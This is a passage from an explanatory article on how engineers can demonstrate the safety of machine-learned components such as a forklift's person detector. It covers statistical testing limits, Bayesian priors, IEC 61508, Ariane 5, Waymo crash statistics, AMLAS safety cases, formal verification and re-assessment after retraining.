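In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli also extrapolated from a small program that failed less often as programmers removed its faults. Reaching the target would have required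 removing 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input. If a program gets one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is only 1.3 years. They thought few real systems would benefit, because systems with infrequent inputs usually need more time for each one, and testers must check whether each answer was right. The pressure trip comes close to this exception, but the forklift's detector doesn't, because it processes images continuously.

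Neither paper rules out a statistical claim for SIL 2. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliable" only for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, where SIL 3 begins. A manufacturer with 10,000 trucks on single shifts would collect 3 million hours in about eight weeks. But the manufacturer needs the evidence before it sells trucks that rely on the detector. It could first run the detector on trucks with human drivers and record what the detector would have done, though people may behave differently around a truck with a driver.

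According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. The standard therefore recommends statistical testing most strongly at the level where the required reliability is hardest to demonstrate.

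Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument applies to ordinary software as much as to learned components. They recommended keeping safety functions simple and separate, and designing the surrounding system so that no program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance did this by capping the reliability that could be claimed for software. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time. Safety engineers who trust the pressure trip because they can check all eight of its input combinations are more optimistic than Littlewood and Strigini were, but that check gives them a reason for trust that the detector's builder doesn't have.

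### How many miles would a driverless car need?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers at the time caused about 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The number of test miles a driverless car needs depends on which of these rates it is meant to match and how precise the claim is.

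| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, after a run with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for humans, with an 80% chance that the test detects this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

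A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving to prove the cars safe before releasing them.

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to detect an improvement of only 20%. If a car were only slightly safer than human drivers, its makers would have to drive enough miles to record many deaths before they could distinguish the difference from chance. They would need far fewer miles to show that a much safer car was better than human drivers.

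### Starting with a cautious belief

Engineers usually have some reason to trust a system before the long test begins. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior belief with the test results, but the usual method requires the engineers to say how probable they consider every possible failure rate. Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues in London later helped to develop conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only one limited statement about the prior belief. The analyst then uses the prior belief that fits this statement and gives the lowest final confidence.

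Suppose the forklift's engineers are 80% sure that the rate of dangerous failures is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, and want to claim that it is below 10⁻⁶. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 10⁻⁷, the worst rate their statement allows. It puts the other 20% just above 10⁻⁶, where the truck breaks the limit but still has the best chance of getting through the test. After a million clean hours, the first kind of truck would have survived with probability e^(−0.1), or 0.905, and the second with probability e^(−1), or 0.368. The engineers' confidence in the claim is then at least

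(0.8 × 0.905) ÷ (0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.368) ≈ 0.91

They reach 95% after about 1.7 million hours, instead of the 3 million required by the simple formula, which ignores prior belief. If they had been 90% sure at the start, 830,000 hours would be enough. If they had been only 50% sure, they would need 3.3 million, more than the simple formula requires. The 95% here is the probability that the truck meets the limit, whereas in the simple formula it means that a truck at the limit would fail the test 19 times out of 20.

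But somebody has to justify the 80%. An engineer can point to her complete check of the pressure trip's logic, whereas for the detector she has tests on photographs and experience with earlier models, but can't explain why it should be right about a person it has never seen. Littlewood and Strigini insisted in 1993 that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. Understanding the design is one of the main ways to provide one, so a builder who can't understand the detector has to rely more on testing.

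Critics can also object that nobody holds the least favourable prior, and that small changes in the engineers' statement have strange effects. Suppose the engineers say only that they are 80% sure the truck meets the limit of 10⁻⁶. The worst prior then puts 80% of the probability just below the limit and 20% just above it. Both kinds of truck are equally likely to pass any test, so the confidence stays at 80% even after a billion clean hours.

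Even more drastically, a failure can leave no confidence at all, because the worst prior then puts the original 80% on a failure rate of zero, which the failure has just disproved. Analysts can avoid this by also assuming a failure rate that the truck certainly can't beat, but they then have to defend that belief too. These objections are reasons to state the prior carefully and try several versions of it. Leaving it unstated is no safer, since an assessor who accepts a short test without a stated prior is relying on a belief that nobody has examined.

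### When may a developer call a component proven in use?

IEC 61508 has its own way to turn experience into evidence. Under the 2010 edition, a developer may justify an existing component as proven in use instead of showing that its makers followed the standard's methods. The main conditions are:

- The component has a clearly restricted and specified function.
- The experience comes from one specific configuration of it.
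- The earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and the developer has analysed the effect of any differences.
- Documents show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL.

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 1,000 forklifts in which the same frozen detector only helps to plan routes. Each has run for 2,000 hours a year for two years, or 4 million hours in total across the fleet. If nobody has recorded a missed person, the manufacturer has more than the 3 million hours that SIL 2 requires.

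The other conditions are harder to meet. "Detect people" is a restricted function, but nobody can specify it completely. The experience counts only if every truck used the same weights and the same camera, mounted at the same height. The new warehouses must resemble the old ones in lighting, clothing and the way people work, and it isn't obvious which of these affect the detector. Since a miss had no effect on the brakes, most misses probably went unrecorded. To find them, the manufacturer would need to have kept the images and had people check a large sample.

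According to IEC (2026), the coming third edition of the standard adds new wording, explanations and examples to the annex on proven in use. IEC also says the software part takes in the requirements of a 2016 specification on reusing existing software and extends them to "systematic capability" 3 and 4. These grades describe how well a component's development guards against systematic faults, and correspond to SIL 3 and SIL 4. The new edition also adds requirements on regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after a change.

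Clearer rules will help developers and assessors agree on what counts as similar use, but a developer who relied on operating history alone for SIL 3 would still need 30 million hours of it.

### Ariane 5 and the experience that stopped counting

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its makers had reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the accident to one instruction in that software.

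The instruction converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never got that large, and the designers had decided it needed no protection. On Ariane 5's different flight path, horizontal velocity built up about five times as fast. The number exceeded the limit, and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same program and had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error report from the failed unit as flight data and steered the rocket hard to one side.

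The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it because the software was proven.

Ariane 5 ran the same program as Ariane 4 but had a different operational profile. However often Ariane 4 had flown, its flights could not show how the program would behave at velocities that only Ariane 5 would reach. The board found that a ground test with simulated data from Ariane 5's flight path would have revealed the problem.

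An engineer comparing the two rockets could also have found the problem by reading the program, because the old experience stops applying above the limit of 32,767. The forklift's detector has no such number, so if the builder moves it to a warehouse with darker aisles, nobody can look up the light level at which the old experience stops applying.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has enough mileage for some of RAND's comparisons. Its latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. For each kind of crash, Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault, and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

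| Crashes | Waymo cars | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Any injury, between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Any injury, involving pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Any injury, involving cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% |

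The totals in the first two rows follow from the published differences and percentages. Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals as bars on charts. If we treat the human figures as exact, the counts give a reduction of 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the reductions, even with only three serious crashes.

The human baseline adds more uncertainty than chance does. It comes from police reports and state mileage figures for passenger vehicles, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo corrects for an estimated 32% that go unreported to the police. This raises the baseline by almost half, but even without the correction Waymo's cars would have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than the baseline. The baseline for serious crashes isn't corrected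 for underreporting.

Waymo's own staff did this analysis, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Outside researchers can download the data and repeat the work.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also found a benefit, though a smaller one for crashes overall. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reports that the cars had 68% fewer of the crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge for each record whether a person would have reported it. The cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more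 in Austin, where the sample was small. The study also relied on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily, and the institute's president warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that new cars full of sensors should do better than an average fleet with old cars and distracted drivers, and that the result mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. It found that Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90% lower than those for recent car models and 92% lower than those for the whole population. The newness of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference, although this study wasn't independent of the company either.

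Another possible explanation is that many of the cars are empty and so have nobody inside to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove nearly half of its recent California miles without a passenger. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

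The record is good evidence that people in these cities are safer with Waymo's cars than with average human drivers. It is weaker evidence about the safety of learned components, because it covers a whole system, including several kinds of sensor, cautious driving rules and people who can advise a car remotely. It also combines many software versions. A forklift manufacturer couldn't cite it to support the use of a camera and a neural network.

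Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths, as it acknowledges. At the average American rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, and a count that small could vary greatly by chance. But Waymo may not need RAND's 11 billion miles, because that figure is for a car only 20% safer than human drivers. If Waymo's death rate were really 80% lower, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that it was below the human average. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it could reach that total in roughly a year and a half. Using the local human death rate on city streets would change this estimate, and so would an unusual run of accidents.

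New cities raise the same problem as Ariane 5. Waymo plans to enter Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The five cities in Waymo's record get no appreciable snow, so another 50 million miles in Phoenix would add almost nothing to the evidence about how its cars would handle a Toronto winter. El Español expects human drivers to map the streets and test the cars in each new city before Waymo carries passengers there without a driver.

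## Can a safety case be made for the learned component itself?

A record of failure-free hours is evidence only for conditions like those in which the trucks collected it. A builder who relies on the detector therefore has to argue that its test results apply to the warehouse where it will work. Engineers write this down in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use and environment. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a method, developed at the University of York, for building a safety case for a learned component.

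### How the AMLAS argument runs

The argument starts from the claim that the detector meets the safety requirements the truck's designers gave it. Six stages break this claim into smaller ones, until each rests on a document that an assessor can check. Every stage ends with an argument pattern, a diagram of claims with blanks for the project's own evidence. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and finish training before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and reward.

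In the first step, scoping, the builder describes the truck, the warehouse and the detector's role, and writes down what the detector must achieve, such as reporting any person in the truck's path in time to stop. This requirement depends on the truck's other safeguards. If the truck also has an independent laser scanner that fails in one encounter in 100,000, a detector that misses one person in 1,000 is good enough for SIL 2, with a factor of ten to spare. Without the scanner, the detector must miss fewer than one person in ten million. AMLAS takes the hazard analysis and the acceptable risk as given, so a mistake in either carries through the whole argument.

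In the second stage, the builder turns "in time to stop" into requirements that can be measured on a model. Hawkins and colleagues give the examples of detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating them to within 5 pixels, whatever their pose. The measures have to reflect how dangerous each mistake is. For a car, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30. Experts then review the requirements, or simulate a system that only just meets them to see whether it is safe. This stage depends heavily on judgement, and the example includes no reason why 0.93 should be enough.

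The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the forklift, this means photographs taken from the height of the truck's camera, in every kind of light the warehouse has, with correctly drawn boxes around people and enough people crouching. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although hospitals would use it for women too. A model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors when three specialists labelled its data by resolving their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

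In the data stage, the team produces three separate sets of photographs, for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. It also writes a log of how it collected the photographs and a report on why they are sufficient. An assessor can check whether the photographs cover every posture on the team's list, but deciding whether the list itself is complete takes judgement.

During training, the developers log their decisions, such as the type of network, when they stopped training, and how confident the detector must be before it reports a person. They usually end up with several candidate detectors. One may be better at finding crouching people and another at finding people in dim light, even though both meet every minimum requirement, so the developers must also log why they chose the one they did.

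People who are sufficiently independent of the developers then verify the detector, using photographs the developers have never seen. Developers who know the test images may correct the detector's answers on those images without fixing the underlying weakness. The testers also look for failures between their test points. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance is safe at every tested value except three, so the testers need more data around those three to find how far the unsafe regions extend.

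In the last stage, engineers install the model on the truck and check that the assumptions behind the earlier stages still hold. If the detector needs good light, something has to measure the light. They also predict the detector's mistakes and record how the truck will tolerate each one. They can run the detector in the real warehouse while another system controls the truck, and compare the two systems.

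Hawkins and colleagues illustrate tolerance with a pedestrian detector that can't reach its required accuracy of 80% in every frame. The car instead goes by the majority over a series of frames. This approach depends on an assumption that can change the result by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

### From missed frames to missed people

Suppose the forklift's detector misses a person in 5% of frames, and an encounter lasts 20 frames. To keep the example simple, one detection is enough to make the truck brake in time, so the truck misses the person only if the detector fails in all 20. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance would be

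0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

That is far better than anything IEC 61508 allows a company to claim. But the 20 frames show the same person, in the same coat and the same light. If one person in 1,000 is too hard for the detector to see in any frame, the truck misses at least one person in 1,000, however well the detector handles everybody else.

| People the detector misses in every frame | Frames missed overall | People missed | Dangerous failures per hour, at ten encounters an hour |
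|---|---|---|---|
| None, and all misses are independent | 5% | about 10⁻²⁶ | about 10⁻²⁵ |
| 1 in 10 million | 5% | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶, exactly at the SIL 2 limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| 1 in 20, with no other misses | 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

All four detectors have the same score on frames. If encounters are equally long, that score guarantees only that the truck misses at most one person in 20. To find out which row applies, the testers have to count people instead of frames. A test with 3,000 different people and no misses supports a claim that the truck misses at most one person in 1,000, but the 60,000 frames it produces are evidence about only 3,000 people.

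### Working back from a safety target

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) did the calculation in the other direction, deriving a score for the network from an acceptable risk. Pai complained that earlier work on safety cases for learned components gave little indication of how to derive such scores.

His example is a camera system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if they get too close to a restricted area. The pilots also watch for the signs, so a failure counts as minor, and minor failures are limited to one per 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this allowance among the parts of the system and assuming two signs per flight, Pai gives the sign detector a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000 taxi operations.

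The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails when the network misses seven or more. If *p* is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, the chance of failure is

P = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images the network misses. The result reaches the limit when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings the chance of failure down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000. A network that overlooks the sign in every tenth image would then be good enough.

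Pai concedes that the images aren't independent, since each follows closely on the last. He argues that the formula still works for setting requirements, though not for verifying that the finished system meets them. In his view, a network with random errors lies between a perfect network and one that always fails, so requirements based on random errors are a tolerable minimum.

This defence doesn't justify the 10% figure on its own. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images, and the network misses 9.9% of the images of other signs. Its overall miss rate is just under 10%, but the system fails for at least one sign in 1,000, which is five times the limit of one in 5,000. Pai's requirements also include that limit, and it is the one the testers need to check directly.

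They could do so with 95% confidence after about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a failure. Checking the network's score on single images takes at least 26,393 independent images by the cautious formula Pai uses. Testing whole approaches therefore needs fewer samples here, although each sample is harder to collect.

The example is also easy. Pai left out false alarms and objects that resemble the sign, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic. The target failure rate of one in 1,000 hours is 100 times the SIL 1 limit for a function in continuous use.

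### What can engineers prove about a network?

Testing checks a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Its best-known success with neural networks involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved properties of 45 networks built for this system. Each network had only 300 hidden units and took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both.

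One property was that, within a stated range of distances and speeds, the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. To prove it, a program searches for a counterexample. Each hidden unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. That is too many to check one by one, so the program rules out large groups at once. If no combination can produce the forbidden advice, the property holds for every input in the range.

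Hawkins and colleagues report that this kind of verification was also used to ensure that the regions where the system gives an alert are uniform, with no inconsistent alerts. Another tool, DeepSafe, found regions of inputs for which a network in an unmanned aircraft always advises a weak left turn.

Engineers can't prove "no person is missed" in the same way, because they would have to define the set of all images that contain a person. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be defined as a range of angles and distances, but there is no comparable definition of a person in terms of pixels.

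They can prove only much narrower claims about an image. For one photograph in which the detector finds a person, a tool may show that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, this reveals little about how the network performs in rain. If a worker in a dark coat moves one pixel to the side in front of a white wall, the pixels along the edge of the coat may change by 0.8. The proof doesn't cover the new image, even though it shows the same person in almost the same place.

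A simulator could define the images a proof must cover, for example every image it can produce with a person between 2 and 10 metres away. The proof would then cover only simulated people, and the builder would still have to argue that real workers look enough like the simulated ones. The National Academies also found that methods for proving such guarantees don't scale to large networks.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* is stricter, arguing that formal methods can't determine whether most AI models meet their safety requirements. ACAS Xu shows that this is too sweeping for small networks with a few measurable inputs. On the forklift, a small network might predict the stopping distance from the speed and the load. Engineers could try to prove that, for every permitted speed and load, the network never predicts a shorter distance than a cautious physics formula does. The proof would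 cover the gaps between test points, but it wouldn't help with detecting people.

### SMIRK, a complete case in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians. They believe they were the first outside the team that created the method to apply it comprehensively. SMIRK runs in an industry-grade driving simulator and uses YOLO, a popular type of network that finds and classifies the objects in an image in a single pass. It also checks for images unlike the training data. Researchers and companies in Sweden developed the system and its safety case together and published both for others to reuse.

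The team deliberately set tight limits on the conditions in which SMIRK may operate. Even so, the method calls for 34 items of evidence, and the team reports that the safety case was large. They claim that their evidence for the learned component is sufficient. They tested whether the car brakes in the simulator as well as how the detector scores on still images, because many dangerous mistakes don't show up when engineers test a model on its own.

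Three lessons from the project apply directly to the forklift. Training on simulated images particularly weakened the validity of the negative examples, the scenes without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects somebody has modelled, so it may lack things found in a real warehouse, such as a coat hanging on a rack or a poster of a worker. The team also found it unintuitive to evaluate a detector that draws boxes around objects, and concluded that colleagues need training to interpret the results. For example, engineers have to decide whether a box that covers half a person counts as detecting them.

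As a last lesson, Borg and colleagues advise the whole team to agree on the formula that ranks candidate models. Choosing a formula that treats one missed person as equal to ten false alarms is a safety decision, although it may look like a technical setting.

The published case shows that a team can complete every stage of AMLAS and let outsiders inspect the result, but SMIRK has never been tested on real pedestrians, so the case can't show that the detector would work on a street.

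### An estimator for a car battery

The electric-vehicle case study examines a network that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A conventional monitor checks the estimates against the battery's voltage and temperature and can block estimates that are inconsistent with them. A safety case is easier to make for this estimator than for a person detector, because remaining charge has a precise meaning and engineers can measure it.

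The study works out how an independent assessment could combine ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800, but it doesn't report a completed one. It assigns some possible faults to the monitor, where ordinary tests apply, and others to the network, such as readings that get stuck at a plausible value. According to the study, the network can be free of safety requirements only if the monitor catches every kind of dangerous failure. Otherwise the two share the responsibility, and the network needs its own safety argument.

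The researchers tested the network by corrupting its voltage, current and temperature readings. Each reading is 64 bits long, and they forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage disturbed the estimate most and faults in the temperature least. Yet bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature readings more than the voltage or current readings, so engineers couldn't have predicted the effect on the network from the size of the input error.

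The damage also depended on how full the battery was, because a digit that is already 1 doesn't change when it gets stuck at 1. One such fault in the voltage had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%, and then caused large errors. Testing this fault only on a nearly full battery would have made it look harmless.

These tests provide useful evidence about specific faults but leave important gaps. The training data came from only six discharge cycles, although the worst hazard arises during charging. The researchers consider the results illustrative for charging too, but they didn't test this. They used data recorded at 25 °C, so operation in cold weather would need separate evidence. They also postponed evaluating the monitor, which has to prevent the worst outcome.

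### What would a certificate cover?

Braband and Schäbe (2020) wrote in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that they knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application. SMIRK, a demonstrator, now has one. Neither SMIRK nor the battery estimator is a certified product, and Pai's sign detector is a worked example, so none of them shows an assessor granting an integrity level to a learned component in commercial use. Companies rarely publish their full safety cases, so outsiders can't easily judge a claim that a product has achieved this.

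A buyer offered a "SIL 2 forklift with AI" should therefore find out which part the SIL applies to. The certificate may cover only the computer that runs the detector, or it may cover a conventional scanner that can stop the truck regardless of the detector's output. In both cases, the assessor may not have accepted any claim about how many people the detector misses.

If the certificate does cover the detector, it should identify the exact version of the weights, the camera and its position, and the kind of warehouse. It should also state the miss rate per encounter that the assessor accepted, and whether that figure depends on the scanner. A score for single frames wouldn't be enough, because it could be consistent with any row of the earlier table.

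### Can a learned component have an integrity level?

Jens Braband of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland question how anyone could show that a neural network achieves the safety integrity level (SIL) set for it. They don't object to setting a SIL for AI. A hazard analysis treats the control system as a closed box, so it gives the same SIL whether the box contains relays or a neural network.

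They propose counting the network's mistakes as random failures and giving them part of the numerical allowance. Their example is a machine that sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement, which follows a bell curve in each group. SIL 1 permits a failure probability of 0.1 on demand. They reserve half of this for the hardware and divide the other half as

0.05 = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

The 0.025 covers objects whose measurement falls on the wrong side of the dividing line. The rest covers the chance that the machine estimated the curves wrongly, because it learned them from a limited sample. The calculation works only because Braband and Schäbe assumed that the curves are bell-shaped, and nobody knows the corresponding curves for photographs of people.

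They illustrate the danger of a wrong assumption with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The usual statistics for fitting a straight line agree to at least two decimal places in all four. But one set follows a curve, another contains an outlier, and in a third, a single distant point determines the fitted line. An assessor who saw only the statistics couldn't tell the sets apart, just as an assessor who saw only the 5% frame score couldn't tell the four detectors apart.

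Braband and Schäbe end by challenging readers to build a classifier for a safety function from a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes, without knowing what process produced the points. They ask which assumptions would support a safety argument under a standard such as IEC 61508, and how anyone could check them. Each point has only two coordinates, while a photograph may have a million pixels. If nobody can solve this small problem, they argue, at least some kinds of AI can't be used for safety. Until someone solves it, they see two ways to avoid an extensive assessment: using AI where it isn't relevant to safety, or making a conventional system fully responsible for safety.

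Counting a frozen network's mistakes as random conflicts with IEC 61508, which would class them as systematic. Pai offers a way to reconcile the two. The network always gives the same answer to the same image, but some images arrive more often than others, so adding up the frequencies of all the images it gets wrong gives a probability of failure. This is sound, but the probability applies only to that network with one particular mix of images. A manufacturer would therefore have to state the warehouse conditions along with a detector's SIL, and couldn't print the SIL in a catalogue as a fixed property of the detector. Relays have conditions of use too, but an electrician can measure the current and the temperature, whereas nobody knows all the warehouse conditions that affect the detector.

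Supporters of safety cases can fairly object that Braband and Schäbe hold AI to a stricter requirement than the standard sets for ordinary software, whose SIL depends on development methods rather than a calculated failure rate. But those methods include a full specification and a review of the logic, and the detector's builder has to find substitutes for both.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, tries to make the replacement stricter than an ordinary safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method allows only five kinds of step in an argument: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent one, dividing it into parts, supporting it with a calculation, or connecting it to evidence. The method also requires the team to look for "defeaters", reasons why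 the argument might be wrong.

On the forklift, a team might claim that the detector finds crouching people because it found all 3,000 in a test. A colleague might object that they were all facing the camera. The team can test the detector on people seen from behind, show that the direction they face makes no difference, or record the doubt as a risk it accepts. Looking for objections this way counters the temptation to collect only favourable evidence and gives the assessor a list of doubts to examine.

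Bloomfield and Rushby aim for confidence so firm that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This is very ambitious for a detector whose weaknesses people discover by trial. Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, support the approach but list several unsolved problems. Teams have no agreed way to measure confidence or manage remaining doubts, and no standard way to divide up a claim that would show whether they have missed something. Large cases are also expensive to maintain by hand.

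Chen and colleagues suggest examining each phase of a system's life under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "environment", for example, someone may remember that sunlight fills the warehouse aisles when the loading doors open. Using the headings makes people less likely to overlook such conditions, but it can't show that they have overlooked nothing.

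How much the dispute matters to the forklift's builder depends on whether the forklift has the scanner. With the scanner, a test with 3,000 people can support the required miss rate, and the safety case has to explain why those people represent the ones in the warehouse. A good test of that explanation is whether someone can check its assumptions, as Braband and Schäbe demand. Without the scanner, the builder would need about 30 million encounters without a miss, and no arrangement of claims and defeaters can make up for having only 3,000.

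## What happens to the evidence when the model or the technology changes?

A test in which the detector finds 3,000 people in a row is evidence about one set of weights. When the builder retrains the detector, the weights change, and the assessor has to decide how much of the old safety case still holds. The reactor's pressure trip might need such a reassessment once a decade, while a learned component can need one several times a year.

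### How quickly do standards and models change?

The first edition of IEC 61508 dates from 1998 and the second from 2010. According to IEC, the final vote on Part 1 of the third edition closes in November 2026, more than 16 years after the second.

Learned models change much faster. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines six updates to language models released over about two years. The Llama and Qwen model families each had two updates in that time. In robotics, the company Physical Intelligence presented its model π0 in October 2024 and its successor π0.5 in April 2025. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a continuous cycle in which the company finds poor driving in its records, retrains the system, tests it in simulation and releases it once a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.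 Waymo does not give the interval between releases there.

Suppose the forklift's builder releases a new detector every six months. It would have released more than 30 versions between the second and third editions of IEC 61508. In six months, 100 trucks running day and night accumulate 438,000 hours, about 15% of the 3 million failure-free hours that SIL 2 requires. The builder would need 685 trucks to finish testing each version before the next one replaced it.

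With the independent scanner, one truck can complete the test with 3,000 people in only about 300 hours, so the builder can repeat it for every version. Relying less on the detector also makes the detector much easier to update.

### Retraining the detector after a missed person

One evening, the scanner stops the forklift in front of a worker in a dark coat who is crouching beside a rack. The log shows that the detector missed her in every frame.

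The old detector will stay in service until a better one is ready, so the engineers first lower the speed limit near racks. They then find that the training data contains very few crouching people in dark clothes, and that some of those have no box drawn around them. They correct the labels, add 2,000 new photographs and retrain the detector, and the new version detects the worker.

If the fault had been in the pressure trip, a programmer might have changed one line, and a reviewer could have confirmed that nothing else had changed. Retraining the detector can change all its weights. In the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), the software engineer Martyn Thomas wrote that testers must repeat their tests after a change unless they can show formally that it can't affect reliability. Nobody can show this for a retrained network, so by his rule its tests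 must be repeated.

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Still valid | Hitting a person does the same harm as before |
| Required miss rate of 1 in 1,000 | Still valid | It depends on the hazard and the scanner, not on the weights |
| Training photographs | Mostly valid | The engineers have corrected and extended them |
| Final verification photographs | Valid if the developers haven't seen them | Otherwise the developers may have tuned the detector to them |
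| Reviews of the training program and the code that applies the weights | Still valid | Neither program has changed |
| Tests of the brakes | Still valid | The brakes haven't changed |
| Tests of the scanner in situations that are hard for the detector | Repeat | Different situations may now be hard |
| Test results for the detector | Repeat | They describe the old weights |
| Failure-free operating hours | No longer count directly | The old weights produced them |

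The engineers need to review the hazard analysis if the incident contradicts it, for example by showing that people crouch beside racks far more often than the analysts assumed. Once the images of the missed worker are in the training data, they are no longer useful as a test, so the engineers need photographs of other people in similar coats and postures to test with.

The old detector's operating hours no longer count as evidence, but recordings from those hours can still provide evidence about the new detector. Replaying them through the old detector added no evidence, but the new one may produce different results. Engineers can run thousands of recorded encounters through it in an afternoon.

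However, a recording doesn't change when the car behaves differently. If the car braked early with the old detector and would have braked late with the new one, the recorded images don't show what the camera would have seen between those two moments. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this as the reason for using simulations in which the surrounding traffic responds to the car.

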